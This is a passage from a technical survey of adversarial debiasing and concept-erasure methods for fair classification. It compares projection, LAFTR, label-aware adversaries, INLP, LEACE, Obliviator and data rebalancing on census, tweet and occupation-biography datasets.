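The projection changes a step that would help the adversary into one that hurts it slightly, but the model learns its task much more slowly. The third term is still necessary because the projection alone only stops the model from systematically helping the adversary. Zhang and colleagues expect that random variation between batches would still help it.

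In *Improved Adversarial Learning for Fair Classification*, Celis and Keswani (2019) tested the projection on census records whose income labels they had altered to correlate more strongly with gender. They measured parity by dividing the lower of the two groups' positive prediction rates by the higher. This ratio was higher with the projection at every level of correlation. They also ran a public implementation of Zhang and colleagues' method, which gave everyone the negative prediction on the three most correlated datasets, a result that satisfies every criterion but is useless as a classifier.

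### What the proofs assume

Zhang and colleagues prove that if training settles down, the adversary gains nothing from the model's output. They make three assumptions:

- The adversary's loss L is convex in its own weights U and concave in the model's weights W.
- Some model weights W₀ give everyone the same output, and some adversary weights U₀ ignore the output and do as well as possible without it.
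- Training converges, to W* and U*.

The result then follows from a chain of inequalities:

L(W*, U₀) ≥ L(W*, U*) ≥ L(W₀, U*) ≥ L(W₀, U₀) = L(W*, U₀)

If the first inequality failed, the adversary could lower its loss by moving towards U₀, so training would not have converged. If the second failed, the model could raise the adversary's loss by moving towards W₀. The third holds because U₀ is the adversary's best choice when the output is constant, and the final equality holds because U₀ ignores the output. The chain begins and ends with the same quantity, so all its terms are equal.

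A second argument, based on entropy, connects this to fairness. The entropy H(A) measures uncertainty about the protected attribute, and is the lowest average loss an adversary can reach without information. For the earlier example of 100 male and 100 female applicants, the entropy is ln 2, or 0.693. The perfect classifier accepted 40 men and 20 women, so an accepted person is a man with probability 2/3, and a rejected person is a woman with probability 4/7. An adversary that uses these probabilities has an average loss of 0.669.

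The best possible adversary's loss is the conditional entropy H(A | Ŷ), which is lower than H(A) whenever the predictions depend on the attribute. Demographic parity therefore holds if this loss equals H(A). For equalised odds, the threshold is H(A | Y), the lowest loss the adversary can achieve from the label alone. The perfect classifier's decisions are identical to the labels, so adding them to the adversary's input leaves the loss at 0.669, and the classifier satisfies equalised odds.

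This example also suggests that the parity gap can be large even when the adversary performs close to chance. A gap of 20 points lowered the adversary's loss by only 3.5%.

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that most neural networks don't meet their assumptions. Convexity fails once the adversary has hidden layers. Concavity fails even in the three-weight example, where the adversary's loss is log(1 + e^(−2w)), a convex function of the encoder's weight w. They also assume convergence, which the other conditions don't imply. For example, if the loss is u · w, with the model raising it and the adversary lowering it, simultaneous steps of a fixed size spiral away from the balance point. The entropy argument, like the earlier bounds, also needs an optimal adversary.

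Celis and Keswani do prove convergence for the projection, again assuming concavity. But in their version the model and the adversary are both trained to increase the same function, so the proof doesn't cover the case where they compete.

Zhang and colleagues extend the entropy argument to continuous attributes such as age. But *A Fair Pricing Model via Adversarial Learning* (2022) limits the method to binary attributes, because it does not generally produce equalised odds for continuous ones. This is probably because an adversary trained by ordinary regression predicts only the average age for each output, so it can miss differences in the spread of ages between two outputs with the same average.

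### Cancelling a proxy

A small synthetic example from Zhang and colleagues shows how a model can reach parity without ignoring the protected attribute. The attribute r is 0 or 1 with equal probability. A hidden quantity v is normally distributed around r, and two measurements of it, u and w, are each normally distributed around v. All three distributions have a variance of 1. The model receives r and u and predicts whether w is positive.

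Ordinary logistic regression learned the probability σ(0.7u + 0.7r), where σ is the logistic function. Deleting r would not make the predictions independent of r, since u is on average one unit higher when r = 1. With an adversary, the model learned σ(0.6u − 0.6r + 0.6). The negative weight on r cancels the difference in u, because u − r has the same distribution in both groups.

The formulas imply these rates of positive predictions, with a cut-off at 50%:

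| | r = 0 | r = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| True rate | 50% | 76% |
| Ordinary model | 50% | 92% |
| Rule that uses only whether u > 0 | 50% | 76% |
| Debiased model | 76% | 76% |

The ordinary model exaggerates the true difference, and the debiased model removes it. As a result, a person with r = 1 needs a u one unit higher than a person with r = 0 to get the same score, which some people would consider unfair in itself. The correction also requires the model to receive r or infer it. Otherwise, the model would have to rely less on u and would lose accuracy.

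### Doctor and nurse

The first real test used word analogies, such as "man is to woman as he is to what?". The usual method represents words as vectors, adds the second and third, subtracts the first, and finds the word nearest the result. Zhang and colleagues took word vectors trained on Wikipedia and computed a gender direction from the differences between ten pairs of male and female words. The protected variable was the component of the correct answer's vector along this direction.

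Their model computed v = x₂ + x₃ − x₁ from the three given words and could modify it with a single learned vector w:

ŷ = v − w(w · v)

If w pointed exactly along the gender direction and had length 1, this would delete the gender component. The dot product of w with the gender direction was 0.08 without an adversary and 0.55 with one, so w moved only part of the way towards that direction. If the gender direction has length 1, a vector lying along it keeps 1 − 0.55², or about 70%, of its gender component. That may help explain why "he is to she" still worked as an analogy.

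These were the nearest words for "he : she :: doctor : ?":

| Rank | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | nurse | nurse |
| 2 | nanny | obstetrician |
| 3 | fiancée | pediatrician |
| 4 | maid | dentist |
| 5 | fiancé | surgeon |
| 6 | mother | physician |

The list changed from women's roles to mostly medical jobs. "Nurse" stayed first, which Zhang and colleagues say is because it is the nearest word to "doctor" in these vectors. But this is one example, and they don't report how many biased analogies disappeared or how many correct ones survived.

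Analogies are also a poor test of bias. Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot (2019), in *Fair is Better than Sensational*, note that standard programs exclude the words in the question from the possible answers, so "doctor" cannot be the answer to a question that contains it. When they removed this restriction and tested vectors trained on Google News, two of three common formulas returned "doctor" instead of "nurse". "Doctor" is missing from both of Zhang and colleagues' lists, so their program probably had the same restriction. Removing it doesn't produce a good test either. On a standard set of analogies with known answers, the accuracy of the most common formula fell from 74% to 21%, mostly because it returned a word from the question. Nissim and colleagues accept that word vectors contain human biases and argue only that analogies measure them badly.

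### Error rates for income

The second test used the Adult census data, with gender as the protected attribute and equalised odds as the goal. The model was a logistic regression, and the adversary received the model's output and the true income label. Overall accuracy fell from 86.0% to 84.5%.

| | Women before | Women after | Men before | Men after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 2.5% | 6.5% | 9.2% | 7.0% |
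| False negative rate | 44.9% | 44.6% | 36.7% | 43.5% |

Both gaps between men and women nearly closed, from 6.7 to 0.5 points for false positives and from 8.2 to 1.1 for false negatives. The false-negative gap narrowed almost entirely because results for men got worse. The debiased model correctly identified two more high-earning women (327 instead of 325) and 222 fewer high-earning men. It also wrongly predicted a high income for 313 women, up from 120. Equalised odds permits this because it only compares error rates between the groups.

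The model still predicted a high income for 21.9% of men and 11.8% of women. This 10-point gap, down from 17, is consistent with equalised odds because the base rates differ. Zhang and colleagues found that neither remaining difference in error rates was statistically significant. But the test set included only 590 high-earning women, so the difference in false negative rates is uncertain by more than 4 points either way.

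Training was difficult, and at first the models often ended up closer to demographic parity than to equalised odds. It helped to increase α with the square root of the number of steps while reducing the step size. Even so, Zhang and colleagues report that poor settings quickly cause training to diverge.

### Representations for unknown users

An adversary that receives only the output constrains only that output. If a company shares the hidden representation, other people can train new classifiers on it, and those may treat men and women very differently. Madras and colleagues designed LAFTR for this situation, in which a data owner trains an encoder and sells the representations to vendors whose tasks are unknown. Some vendors don't care about fairness and others want to discriminate. The adversary represents the worst vendor, so it takes the representation itself as input.

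They match its objective to the chosen criterion. Let e be the adversary's average error within a group, or within a group that shares a label:

- Demographic parity: 1 − (e_men + e_women)
- Equal opportunity: the same sum, using only people with the favoured label
- Equalised odds: 2 − (the sum of e over all four combinations of gender and label), with the label as an extra input

Random guessing gives zero in each case. If the best adversary misclassifies 40% of the men and 40% of the women, the parity objective is 0.2, and no vendor's classifier can have a parity gap above 20 points.

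Madras and colleagues tested this on health insurance records, where the protected attribute was being over 70. They trained an encoder using equalised odds for one label, an index of the risk of death, and froze it. They then trained ordinary classifiers on its representations for ten new tasks, such as predicting whether a patient had claimed for a particular condition. They measured unfairness as the gap in false positive rates plus the gap in false negative rates. Average unfairness was 0.26 for classifiers trained on the raw data, 0.25 with an encoder whose adversary received only the output and label, and 0.16 with LAFTR.

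This result is better than the theory guarantees. The bound for equalised odds applies only to error rates measured against the label used in training. Only the parity bound covers every later task, because parity doesn't involve a label. The representations still contained some information about age. An attacker predicted the age group with 76.1% accuracy, compared with 78.7% for an encoder trained without fairness constraints and about 74% for always guessing the larger group.

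An adversary that reads the representation may also make training more stable. *FFB* (Han, Chi and colleagues, 2023) compared fairness methods in 45,079 training runs, mostly on tabular data and images. Adversaries that read the output gave scattered results, and changing their strength did not reliably change fairness. LAFTR, whose adversary reads the representation, had the most stable fairness of the methods tested. But the benchmark used gradient reversal for both kinds of adversary, so it did not test Zhang and colleagues' projection.

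### A label-aware adversary for text

Han, Baldwin and Cohn (2022), in *Towards Equal Opportunity Fairness through Adversarial Learning*, used the true class label in adversarial training on text. Their adversary passes the representation through two layers and adds the outputs. All texts share one layer, and the other is specific to the text's true class, so the nurse and surgeon classes have different layers. The adversary can then learn clues to gender that apply only among surgeons.

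They used the tweets from their earlier work and the *Bias in Bios* biographies. The tweets had skewed training data, with two varieties of English as a proxy for race. For the biographies, they combined gender with the wealth of the person's country, which gave four groups. For each method, they chose the fairest models that lost at most 5% of accuracy on development data. The table shows averages over five runs. The gap summarises differences in true positive rates over all classes. For the biographies, it adds up the deviations of four groups, so it is larger than the gender gaps reported earlier.

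| Adversary | Tweet accuracy | Tweet gap | Biography accuracy | Biography gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.3 | 38.8 | 81.5 | 44.5 |
| Standard | 68.1 | 7.1 | 77.2 | 38.0 |
| Standard, larger network | 72.5 | 8.0 | 77.9 | 37.9 |
| Label as a plain extra input | 67.9 | 6.3 | 77.6 | 40.1 |
| One adversary per class | 68.3 | 4.7 | 77.6 | 34.5 |
| Label-aware | 70.3 | 4.8 | 77.6 | 36.3 |

The label-aware adversary left smaller gaps than the standard one on both tasks. A larger standard adversary did not match it, so the extra weights alone don't explain the gain. On tweets, its main advantage may be reliability, since accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.5 points across the five runs, compared with about 10 for the standard adversary. On biographies, most of the original gap remained with either kind of adversary.

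Han and colleagues conclude that their design beats one adversary per class. It does on average, but separate adversaries left a smaller gap on the biographies at this accuracy limit.

### The label as an input or as a filter

Both kinds of conditioning need the true task label for every example the adversary trains on. An adversary for demographic parity doesn't need these labels, so researchers could use race labels from an unrelated set of tweets.

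Filtering by label is simple when only one label matters, as with Google's false positives, because the adversary needs attribute labels only for people with that label. Equalised odds requires a filter for every label, so 28 occupations would need 28 adversaries, some with few examples. Han and colleagues' training data, for instance, had only 221 rappers with labels for both gender and wealth. A single adversary that takes the label as an input can use what it learns from one occupation on the others.

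In theory the two approaches have the same goal when there are two labels and the adversaries are optimal:

H(A | Ŷ, Y) = P(Y = 0) · H(A | Ŷ, Y = 0) + P(Y = 1) · H(A | Ŷ, Y = 1)

The left side is the best loss for one adversary that receives the label. The right side is the weighted average of the best losses for two adversaries, each trained on one label. Predictions that satisfy equalised odds don't help the adversaries on either side. When predictions violate equalised odds, the two approaches can give the labels different weights. Only about a quarter of the people in the census data are high earners, so they have little effect on a single adversary's average loss unless someone reweights it, as Madras and colleagues do.

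A single adversary must also be able to treat the prediction differently for each label. In the earlier example, true and false positive rates were 0.7 and 0.1 for men and 0.6 and 0.2 for women, with equal numbers in all four combinations. A positive prediction suggests a man among high earners and a woman among low earners. A logistic regression that adds the prediction and the label has only one weight for the prediction, and its best value is zero because the two effects cancel. The adversary therefore detects nothing, even though equalised odds fails. Zhang and colleagues avoided this by also giving their adversary the prediction multiplied by y and by 1 − y, which allows a separate weight for each label.

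Experiments slightly favour separate adversaries for equalised odds. In *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations*, Zhao, Coston and colleagues (2019) trained one adversary for each income label on the Adult data and reduced the equalised odds gap more than LAFTR did with a single adversary. They attribute this to the pair of adversaries being stronger, but they also used a different loss function, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of using separate adversaries.

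Filtering also makes it easy to reuse guarantees designed for parity. *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference* (2025) gives a method for keeping the parity gap below a chosen limit with a chosen probability. The method limits the equal opportunity gap when applied only to people with the positive label. To limit both error gaps with 95% confidence, it has to meet the limit for each label with 97.5% confidence.

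Neither approach hides the attribute completely, and neither should. *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* (2026) notes that representations can match across groups within each label and still differ overall when the groups' base rates differ. A representation of the census records that perfectly encoded income and nothing else would satisfy equalised odds, but an attacker could still use it to guess gender better than chance.

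## Tweets and author race: what the adversary leaves behind

Several of the bounds so far hold only if the best possible adversary fails. Elazar and Goldberg tested how far a trained adversary falls short of the best possible one on text. They wanted data on hiring or credit but found no suitable public dataset, so they used tweets. One task was to predict whether a tweet was positive or negative. They labeled each tweet by its emojis, then deleted the emojis. The other task was to predict whether a tweet had mentioned another user, after the mentions were deleted. Neither task has an inherent link to race, gender or age.

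### Labels inferred from dialect and place

The race labels came from a corpus of 59.2 million tweets by 2.8 million users. Its creators estimated each author's race from the author's location and the words in the tweet. Elazar and Goldberg used African American English and Standard American English as proxies for Black and white authors.

The race label partly measures dialect, which limits what the results can show about race. A Black author who writes Standard American English may well count as white, and a model that hides the label completely also has to hide the dialect. Race is probably easier to predict here than from an ordinary tweet, because Elazar and Goldberg, who call this an extreme case, kept only labels with a confidence above 80%.

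The gender and age labels are more direct. Annotators looked up 436 Twitter users on LinkedIn. They judged gender from the user's name and photograph, and age from a birth date or the year the user began a degree.

### What an attacker recovers

The recurrent encoder, an LSTM, turned each tweet into 300 numbers. Elazar and Goldberg froze the encoder after training and trained an attacker on its representations. The attacker had the same architecture as the adversary and was trained on the same tweets. Except in the skewed training sets, every combination of task label and group was equally common, so guessing gives 50% accuracy.

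The table shows how accurately a classifier predicted the attribute, in per cent. In the first column of figures, the whole network was trained to predict the attribute. The other columns show the accuracy of attackers on encoders trained for the task.

| Task and attribute | Trained on the attribute | Balanced data | Skewed data | Balanced data, with adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, race | 83.9 | 64.5 | 73.5 | 56.0 |
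| Mentions, race | 83.9 | 71.5 | 73.8 | 63.1 |
| Mentions, gender | 67.7 | 60.1 | 64.0 | 58.5 |
| Mentions, age | 64.8 | 59.4 | 59.7 | 57.3 |

Even when trained on equal numbers of positive and negative tweets from each group, a sentiment model encoded enough about the author's race for an attacker to predict it with 64.5% accuracy. Skewing the labels 80 to 20 raised this to 73.5%, because race had become a useful clue to sentiment.

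Large pretrained encoders also leak information about race. DeepMoji, an encoder pretrained to predict emojis in tweets, let an attacker predict race with 84.7% accuracy, slightly higher than the LSTM's accuracy when trained directly on race.

After adversarial training, an attacker could still partly predict an author's race from the encoder, even though training had seemed to work. The adversary's accuracy fell to around 50% and stayed there. In the sentiment model, it was 49.0% after 50 passes through the data, but the attacker reached 56.0% on the same encoder. The attacker's accuracy was 59.7% on 166,000 tweets not used in the adversarial training, and 60.6% on the skewed data.

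The adversary removed information, but the amount varied a lot. It cut the attacker's advantage over guessing by 59% for race in the sentiment model and by only 16% for gender.

### Why an adversary at chance proves little

Suppose a representation is a single number, +1 for tweets by Black authors and −1 for tweets by white authors. Once the adversary learns this rule, the encoder can swap the two values. The adversary is then wrong every time until it learns the opposite rule, and the encoder can swap them back. Averaged over this cycle, the adversary is right half the time, even though an attacker trained on the frozen encoder would be right every time.

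Real training is more complicated, and Elazar and Goldberg don't show that their encoder behaved this way. But the example shows that the adversary's score measures how well one classifier predicts the group while the encoder keeps changing. Independence is a much stronger condition. It requires that the probability of each group be the same for every value of the representation, so that no classifier can do better than guessing.

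One attacker's failure also doesn't prove that the information is gone, because a different classifier may still recover it. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) reports an example from a simplified version of its removal method. Neural attackers scored no better than chance on the output, while a support vector machine, a different type of classifier, reached about 80%. When the researchers compressed the same representations into fewer dimensions, the neural attackers did about as well as the support vector machine, which shows that the information had been there and the neural attackers had failed to learn it.

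Elazar and Goldberg also prove that a representation truly independent of race would guarantee demographic parity. They claim it would also guarantee equalised odds on balanced data, but that doesn't follow, because error rates can still differ between the groups, as in the earlier example of a balanced census set.

### Where the remaining information sits

Overfitting alone does not explain the attacker's success. If the encoder and adversary had removed information about race only from the encodings of tweets they trained on, an attacker should fail on those tweets and succeed on others. Elazar and Goldberg trained attackers on 90% of the training tweets and tested them on the remaining 10%. Accuracy ranged from 58.1% to 64.3%, so information about race remained even in the encodings of the training tweets.

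They then looked at which tweets revealed their authors' race. They trained the sentiment model with ten random seeds and trained a separate attacker for each resulting model. At least nine of the ten attackers agreed on 946 of about 10,000 tweets, and their shared prediction was correct for 776 of those, or 82%. An average accuracy in the fifties can therefore hide a minority of authors whose group is fairly easy to identify. Some of these tweets contained spellings or grammar that hinted at the author's group, such as "Naw" or "Going over Bae house".

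Rare words seem to be part of the reason. Tweets that the attackers classified consistently contained words that were significantly less frequent in the training data than those in tweets on which the attackers split evenly. A rare word gets few updates during training, so its vector may keep its association with one group.

The recurrent layer mattered more than the word vectors, though. Elazar and Goldberg combined the word vectors of one encoder with the recurrent layer of another. "Leaky" parts come from the model trained without an adversary, and "guarded" parts come from their best adversarial model. The figures show the attacker's accuracy at predicting race.

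| | Leaky word vectors | Guarded word vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Leaky recurrent layer | 64.5% | 67.8% |
| Guarded recurrent layer | 59.3% | 54.8% |

These parts had not been trained together, so the mixed encoders are a little artificial. They still supported sentiment prediction at 65.4% and 60.9%, not far from the original models' results.

### Stronger adversaries

The obvious remedy is a stronger adversary. Elazar and Goldberg tried larger hidden layers, a larger λ and several adversaries at once, each starting from different random weights. These are some of their results for sentiment and race, again as accuracy in per cent:

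| Adversary | Balanced: sentiment | Balanced: race | Skewed: sentiment | Skewed: race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.4 | 64.5 | 79.5 | 73.5 |
| Standard (300 units, λ = 1) | 64.7 | 56.0 | 76.8 | 60.6 |
| 8,000 units | 65.0 | 57.1 | 73.6 | 68.7 |
| λ = 3 | 65.8 | 60.2 | 71.5 | 62.0 |
| λ = 5 | 50.0 | – | 50.0 | – |
| Two adversaries | 62.4 | 57.4 | 70.6 | 70.8 |
| Five adversaries | 63.8 | 54.8 | 71.5 | 58.6 |

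Using five adversaries together was the only setup that beat the standard adversary on both datasets, but it lowered sentiment accuracy on the skewed data by another five points. At λ = 5 the model never learned the task. With five adversaries, its accuracy stayed at chance for the first five passes through the data before it began to learn, and with ten it learned nothing. Larger adversaries helped with gender and age, but the best size was 8,000 units for gender and 500 for age. The results show so little pattern that some of these differences may just be noise.

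Several adversaries help only if they find different clues, and random starting weights don't ensure that. Han, Baldwin and Cohn (2021), in *Diverse Adversaries for Mitigating Bias in Training*, add a penalty that keeps them apart. If Hᵢ holds the hidden values of adversary i for a batch of tweets, the penalty is

λ_diff · Σ ‖HᵢᵀHⱼ‖², summed over every pair of different adversaries

The penalty is zero when the hidden features of each pair of adversaries are orthogonal, meaning that no feature of one overlaps with any feature of the other. The penalty makes it harder for the three adversaries to use the same clue, but it doesn't guarantee anything about what they miss.

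Han and colleagues trained two layers on top of a frozen DeepMoji encoder, again with skewed training tweets and balanced test tweets. They used a linear attacker to measure leakage from the last hidden layer and from the model's output. The figures are averages over ten runs.

| Model | Sentiment accuracy | Race from hidden layer | Race from output |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adversary | 71.6 | 85.6 | 70.1 |
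| One adversary | 74.3 | 84.3 | 61.5 |
| Three adversaries | 74.1 | 85.3 | 63.2 |
| Three diverse adversaries | 74.5 | 84.5 | 61.1 |

The adversaries hardly changed the hidden layer, but the output revealed much less about race. The diverse adversaries did not reduce leakage noticeably more than a single one, but they made the true positive rate gap smaller and more consistent, at 8.4 points (standard deviation 1.8) compared with 13.0 points (standard deviation 3.8) for one adversary.

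Han and colleagues attribute the leakage in the hidden layer to the frozen encoder. I doubt this is the whole explanation, since later methods remove far more from frozen representations.

 Their adversaries also had a learning rate ten times lower than the main model's, which may have left them weak.

### A loss that rewards uncertainty

The Adversarial Scrubber changes what the encoder aims for. Basu Roy Chowdhury, Ghosh and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Scrubbing of Demographic Information for Text Classification*, put a small network, the scrubber, between BERT and the prediction layer, and train everything except the adversary to minimise

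L_task − λ₁ · H + λ₂ · δ

Here H is the entropy of the adversary's prediction, which is highest when the adversary gives each group the same probability, and δ is the probability it gives to the correct group. Gradient reversal rewards the encoder most when the adversary gives a high probability to the wrong group, which the encoder can achieve by swapping +1 and −1. Swapping them leaves the entropy unchanged, but the δ term has the same weakness as gradient reversal. With two groups, Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues found that the model learned to make the adversary pick the opposite group and a new attacker could still recover the attribute, so they used δ only on a dataset with three groups.

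On tweets with race labels, an attacker could predict race with an F1 of 81.7 from BERT trained for sentiment without an adversary. The scrubber lowered this to 58.2, against a random baseline of 50, while sentiment F1 fell from 76.9 to 72.9. On the tweets with gender and age labels, attackers' scores fell to about chance with almost no loss in task performance. The scrubber removed more information about race than Elazar and Goldberg's five adversaries did, but it also left more, because BERT had encoded more to begin with.

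Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues prove that their method does not leak the attribute, under assumptions much like those of Zhang and colleagues, including that training converges and the adversary is optimal. The proof also treats the encoder as if it were trained only to defeat the adversary, although its loss includes a term for the task. In practice, the method still leaked race, so the guarantee did not hold.

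Their attackers were also fairly weak, since they were small networks with default settings. Akbari and colleagues retested the scrubber and several other methods on fine-tuned BERT, and reported the result of the best of ten attackers for each method. Even against the most successful of these methods, the best attacker predicted the attribute 12 to 14 points more accurately than always guessing the larger group would.

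### Linear projection

Linear projection avoids the contest between two networks. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, introduced iterative nullspace projection, or INLP, which works on a finished encoder:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the attribute. Its weights form a direction w, scaled to length 1.
2. Remove that direction from every representation: x′ = x − (w · x)w.
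3. Train a new classifier on the results and repeat until none beats guessing.
4. Retrain the prediction layer on the projected representations.

For example, if w = (0.6, 0.8) and x = (2, 1), then w · x = 2 and x′ = (0.8, −0.6). The classifier's score for x′ is 0.48 − 0.48 = 0, and the same calculation gives 0 for any other x. One round is rarely enough because other directions also carry information about the attribute.

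The projection provably disables every classifier found during the procedure. The goal is linear guarding, meaning that no linear classifier can beat always guessing the larger group. Ravfogel and colleagues ran 35 rounds on word vectors to remove gender associations. A linear classifier's accuracy at separating male-biased from female-biased words fell from 100% to 49.3%, but a network with one hidden layer still reached 85.0%.

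On the skewed tweets, Han and colleagues found that INLP lowered a linear attacker's accuracy on the hidden layer from 85.6% to 66.6%, far more than any of their adversaries did. It also lowered sentiment accuracy by three points, whereas the adversaries raised it.

Later methods reach linear guarding in a single step. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) projects away one direction based on the groups' averages, and reports guarding comparable to INLP's 35 rounds with less disturbance to the other vectors. *LEACE* (2023) gives an exact formula that makes the covariance between the representation and the attribute zero. In the notation of *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026), it is

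r(x) = x − Σ^(1/2) P Σ^(+1/2) (x − μ)

where μ is the average representation and Σ the covariance matrix. Read from right to left, the formula centres x, rescales the space so that every direction varies equally, picks out the part related to the attribute with the projection P, undoes the scaling and subtracts the result. For an attribute with two groups it removes at most one direction. Among all linear maps with a constant shift that achieve linear guarding, it changes the representations least on average.

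One variant uses each person's group to equalize the group averages. If men average 2 on some coordinate and women average 0, with equal numbers of each, it subtracts 1 from every man's value and adds 1 to every woman's. Both groups then average 1, but each distribution keeps its shape.

Two groups can have the same average representation and still be easy to tell apart. Suppose half of group A has the representation (1, 1) and half (−1, −1), while half of group B has (1, −1) and half (−1, 1). Both groups average (0, 0), so LEACE has nothing to remove, and logistic regression can do no better than give everyone a probability of 50%. But multiplying the two coordinates gives 1 for everyone in A and −1 for everyone in B, which identifies the group every time.

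Even a linear decision rule can treat these groups differently. A rule that accepts people whose coordinates sum to more than 1 accepts half of group A and nobody from group B. LEACE's guarantee covers a linear classifier's average loss, but not every decision based on a linear score. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* makes a similar point about how well such scores rank people.

### Non-linear erasure

*Shielded Representations* (2023) extends INLP by replacing the linear classifier with a neural network. If the network gives a group the probability p, the method penalises

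½ · (log p − log(1 − p))²

This is zero at p = 0.5 and about 2.4 at p = 0.9. With a suitable step size, lowering it moves each representation straight towards the network's decision boundary, as estimated from the network's slope at that point. For a linear classifier, this is the same as INLP's projection. For a neural network, different texts move in different directions, and the method doesn't have to delete a dimension in each round. But each round targets only the network just trained, so another network may still be able to predict the protected attribute.

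Obliviator, the method of Akbari and colleagues, doesn't rely on a particular classifier. It minimises a measure of dependence called HSIC, the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion:

HSIC = (1/n²) · trace(K H L H)

K contains the similarity between each pair of texts' representations, L contains the similarity between their attributes, and H subtracts the averages. HSIC is high when texts from the same group have more similar representations than texts from different groups. In the four-point example, a standard similarity measure gives an average of 0.51 within a group and 0.14 between groups, so HSIC detects the dependence that LEACE misses. With suitable similarity measures and unlimited data, HSIC is zero only if the representation and the attribute are independent.

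Obliviator alternates between training a small network to lower HSIC for the attribute while preserving other information, and re-expressing the network's output so that the useful information is easier to keep in the next round. It brought the accuracy of the best of ten attackers close to the majority rate on both tweet tasks and on the biographies. With the best earlier methods, attacker accuracy on frozen BERT representations had stayed 8 to 12 points above the majority rate.

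The loss in performance from removing race information depended heavily on the data. Akbari and colleagues applied Obliviator to DeepMoji representations of tweets, without using the sentiment labels, until attackers could predict race with only 55% accuracy. The researchers varied how strongly race and sentiment were linked. The last column is a calculation added here for comparison.

| Share of one group among positive tweets | Sentiment accuracy before | Sentiment accuracy after | Calculated limit |
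|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75.4 | 74.5 | none |
| 60% | 75.6 | 69.6 | 75.0 |
| 70% | 74.2 | 62.8 | 62.5 |
| 80% | 72.4 | 57.8 | 58.3 |

Hiding race lowered sentiment accuracy by about one point on balanced data and almost 15 on the most skewed. Akbari and colleagues attribute this to skewed samples giving a biased estimate of the dependence. There is also a simpler reason to expect a large drop. With an 80% skew, an attacker can guess race from predicted sentiment, so a method that hides race has to hide much of the sentiment as well. If sentiment accuracy is a, and errors are equally common in both groups, the attacker is right with probability 0.8a + 0.2(1 − a) on equally skewed tweets. Keeping this at 55% requires a to be at most 58.3%, close to what Obliviator achieved.

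The newest method keeps more of the information other than the protected attribute. In *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026) train an encoder to compress each representation into a code of 512 numbers and a decoder to rebuild the original from the code plus the attribute. Since the decoder receives the attribute separately, the code doesn't need to contain it. The loss is the reconstruction error plus a multiple of the HSIC between the code and the attribute, with no adversary. On the biographies, when accuracy at predicting gender was close to the majority rate, classifiers could still predict occupation from the codes with about 74% accuracy, compared with 56% to 61% for Obliviator.

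Simai and colleagues prove that if reconstruction is perfect and the code is independent of the attribute, the code keeps everything except the attribute. The proof assumes that the rest of the information is independent of the attribute. Real text often violates this assumption, as when most nurses are women. When the researchers gradually broke the assumption in a simulation, attackers still predicted the attribute no better than chance, but the code lost more and more of the information linked to it.

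The proof also describes an ideal result and doesn't show that training will reach it. On the sentiment tweets, three other types of attacker predicted race with 62.4% to 64.1% accuracy, compared with 63.1% for always guessing the larger group. On the mention tweets, where that baseline is 50.1%, they reached 52.9% to 57.3%.

Simai and colleagues also tested for independence without training an attacker. They compared the HSIC between the codes and the race labels with its values after shuffling the labels, using a threshold that would wrongly reject independence in about one in 20 samples. With 1,000 tweets per sample, the test rejected independence in all 20 samples for unmodified BERT but in none of the 20 for the codes on either task. With 5,000 tweets, it rejected independence for the codes in 13 of 20 samples for mentions and 10 of 20 for sentiment. The codes therefore still contain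 a weak trace of the author's race label, which the test missed with 1,000 tweets but often detected with 5,000.

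## Occupation biographies: rebalancing the data compared with adversarial removal

The methods tested on tweets try to remove the protected attribute from a representation. Rebalancing instead changes the training data so that gender no longer helps predict the label. The main comparison of the two approaches uses *Bias in Bios*, where gender is a strong clue to some labels because women make up about 91% of the nurses and 15% of the surgeons.

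### Naming the occupation

De-Arteaga and colleagues built the dataset by searching web pages from 2014 to 2018 for lines that began with a name, the words "is a" and a job title. They took the occupation from this first sentence and the person's gender from the pronouns, which allows for only two genders. The classifier receives the rest of the biography and chooses one of 28 occupations.

The occupations differ greatly in size as well as in their share of women. These are some of the training counts from Han, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Systematic Evaluation of Predictive Fairness*:

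| Occupation | Men | Women | Share of women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dietitian | 183 | 2,384 | 93% |
| Nurse | 1,127 | 11,189 | 91% |
| Professor | 42,130 | 34,618 | 45% |
| Surgeon | 7,521 | 1,308 | 15% |
| Rapper | 823 | 88 | 10% |
| All 28 occupations | 138,780 | 118,698 | 46% |

Ordinary classifiers pick up these differences. De-Arteaga and colleagues removed first names from the test biographies and swapped words such as "he" and "she", which changed 5.5% of their word-based classifier's predictions. The classifier recognised some female rappers as rappers only after the swap, and it had originally labelled 14.7% of them as models. Across occupations, the gender gap in true positive rates correlated with the share of women at 0.85. Deleting names and pronouns reduced the correlation only to 0.74.

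Researchers still use the dataset, now often by giving language models a biography and an instruction. *Bi-directional Bias Attribution* (2026) reports that Llama-3.1 was 72.4% accurate on a reduced version of the data, with a root mean square gap of 28.5 points. *Bayesian Learning to Select Fair Classifiers* (2026) tests 16 small open models, but measures how much the predicted occupations of men and women differ overall, a form of demographic parity. The training counts imply that even perfect predictions would differ by about 23 points, while one model with an accuracy of only 28.7% had a difference of 13.3 points.

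### Ways to balance the data

Han, Baldwin and Cohn (2021), in *Balancing out Bias*, compared several ways to balance training data. The simplest way to apply them is to multiply each example's loss by a weight. Let n be the number of examples, n_y the number with label y, n_g the number from group g, and n_yg the number with both. There are K labels and G groups. The weights below are calculated from these counts.

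| Goal | Weight | Male nurse | Female nurse | Male professor | Female rapper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal group totals | n / (G · n_g) | 0.93 | 1.08 | 0.93 | 1.08 |
| Equal groups within each label | n_y / (G · n_yg) | 5.46 | 0.55 | 0.91 | 5.18 |
| Equal cells across labels and groups | n / (K · G · n_yg) | 4.08 | 0.41 | 0.11 | 52.25 |

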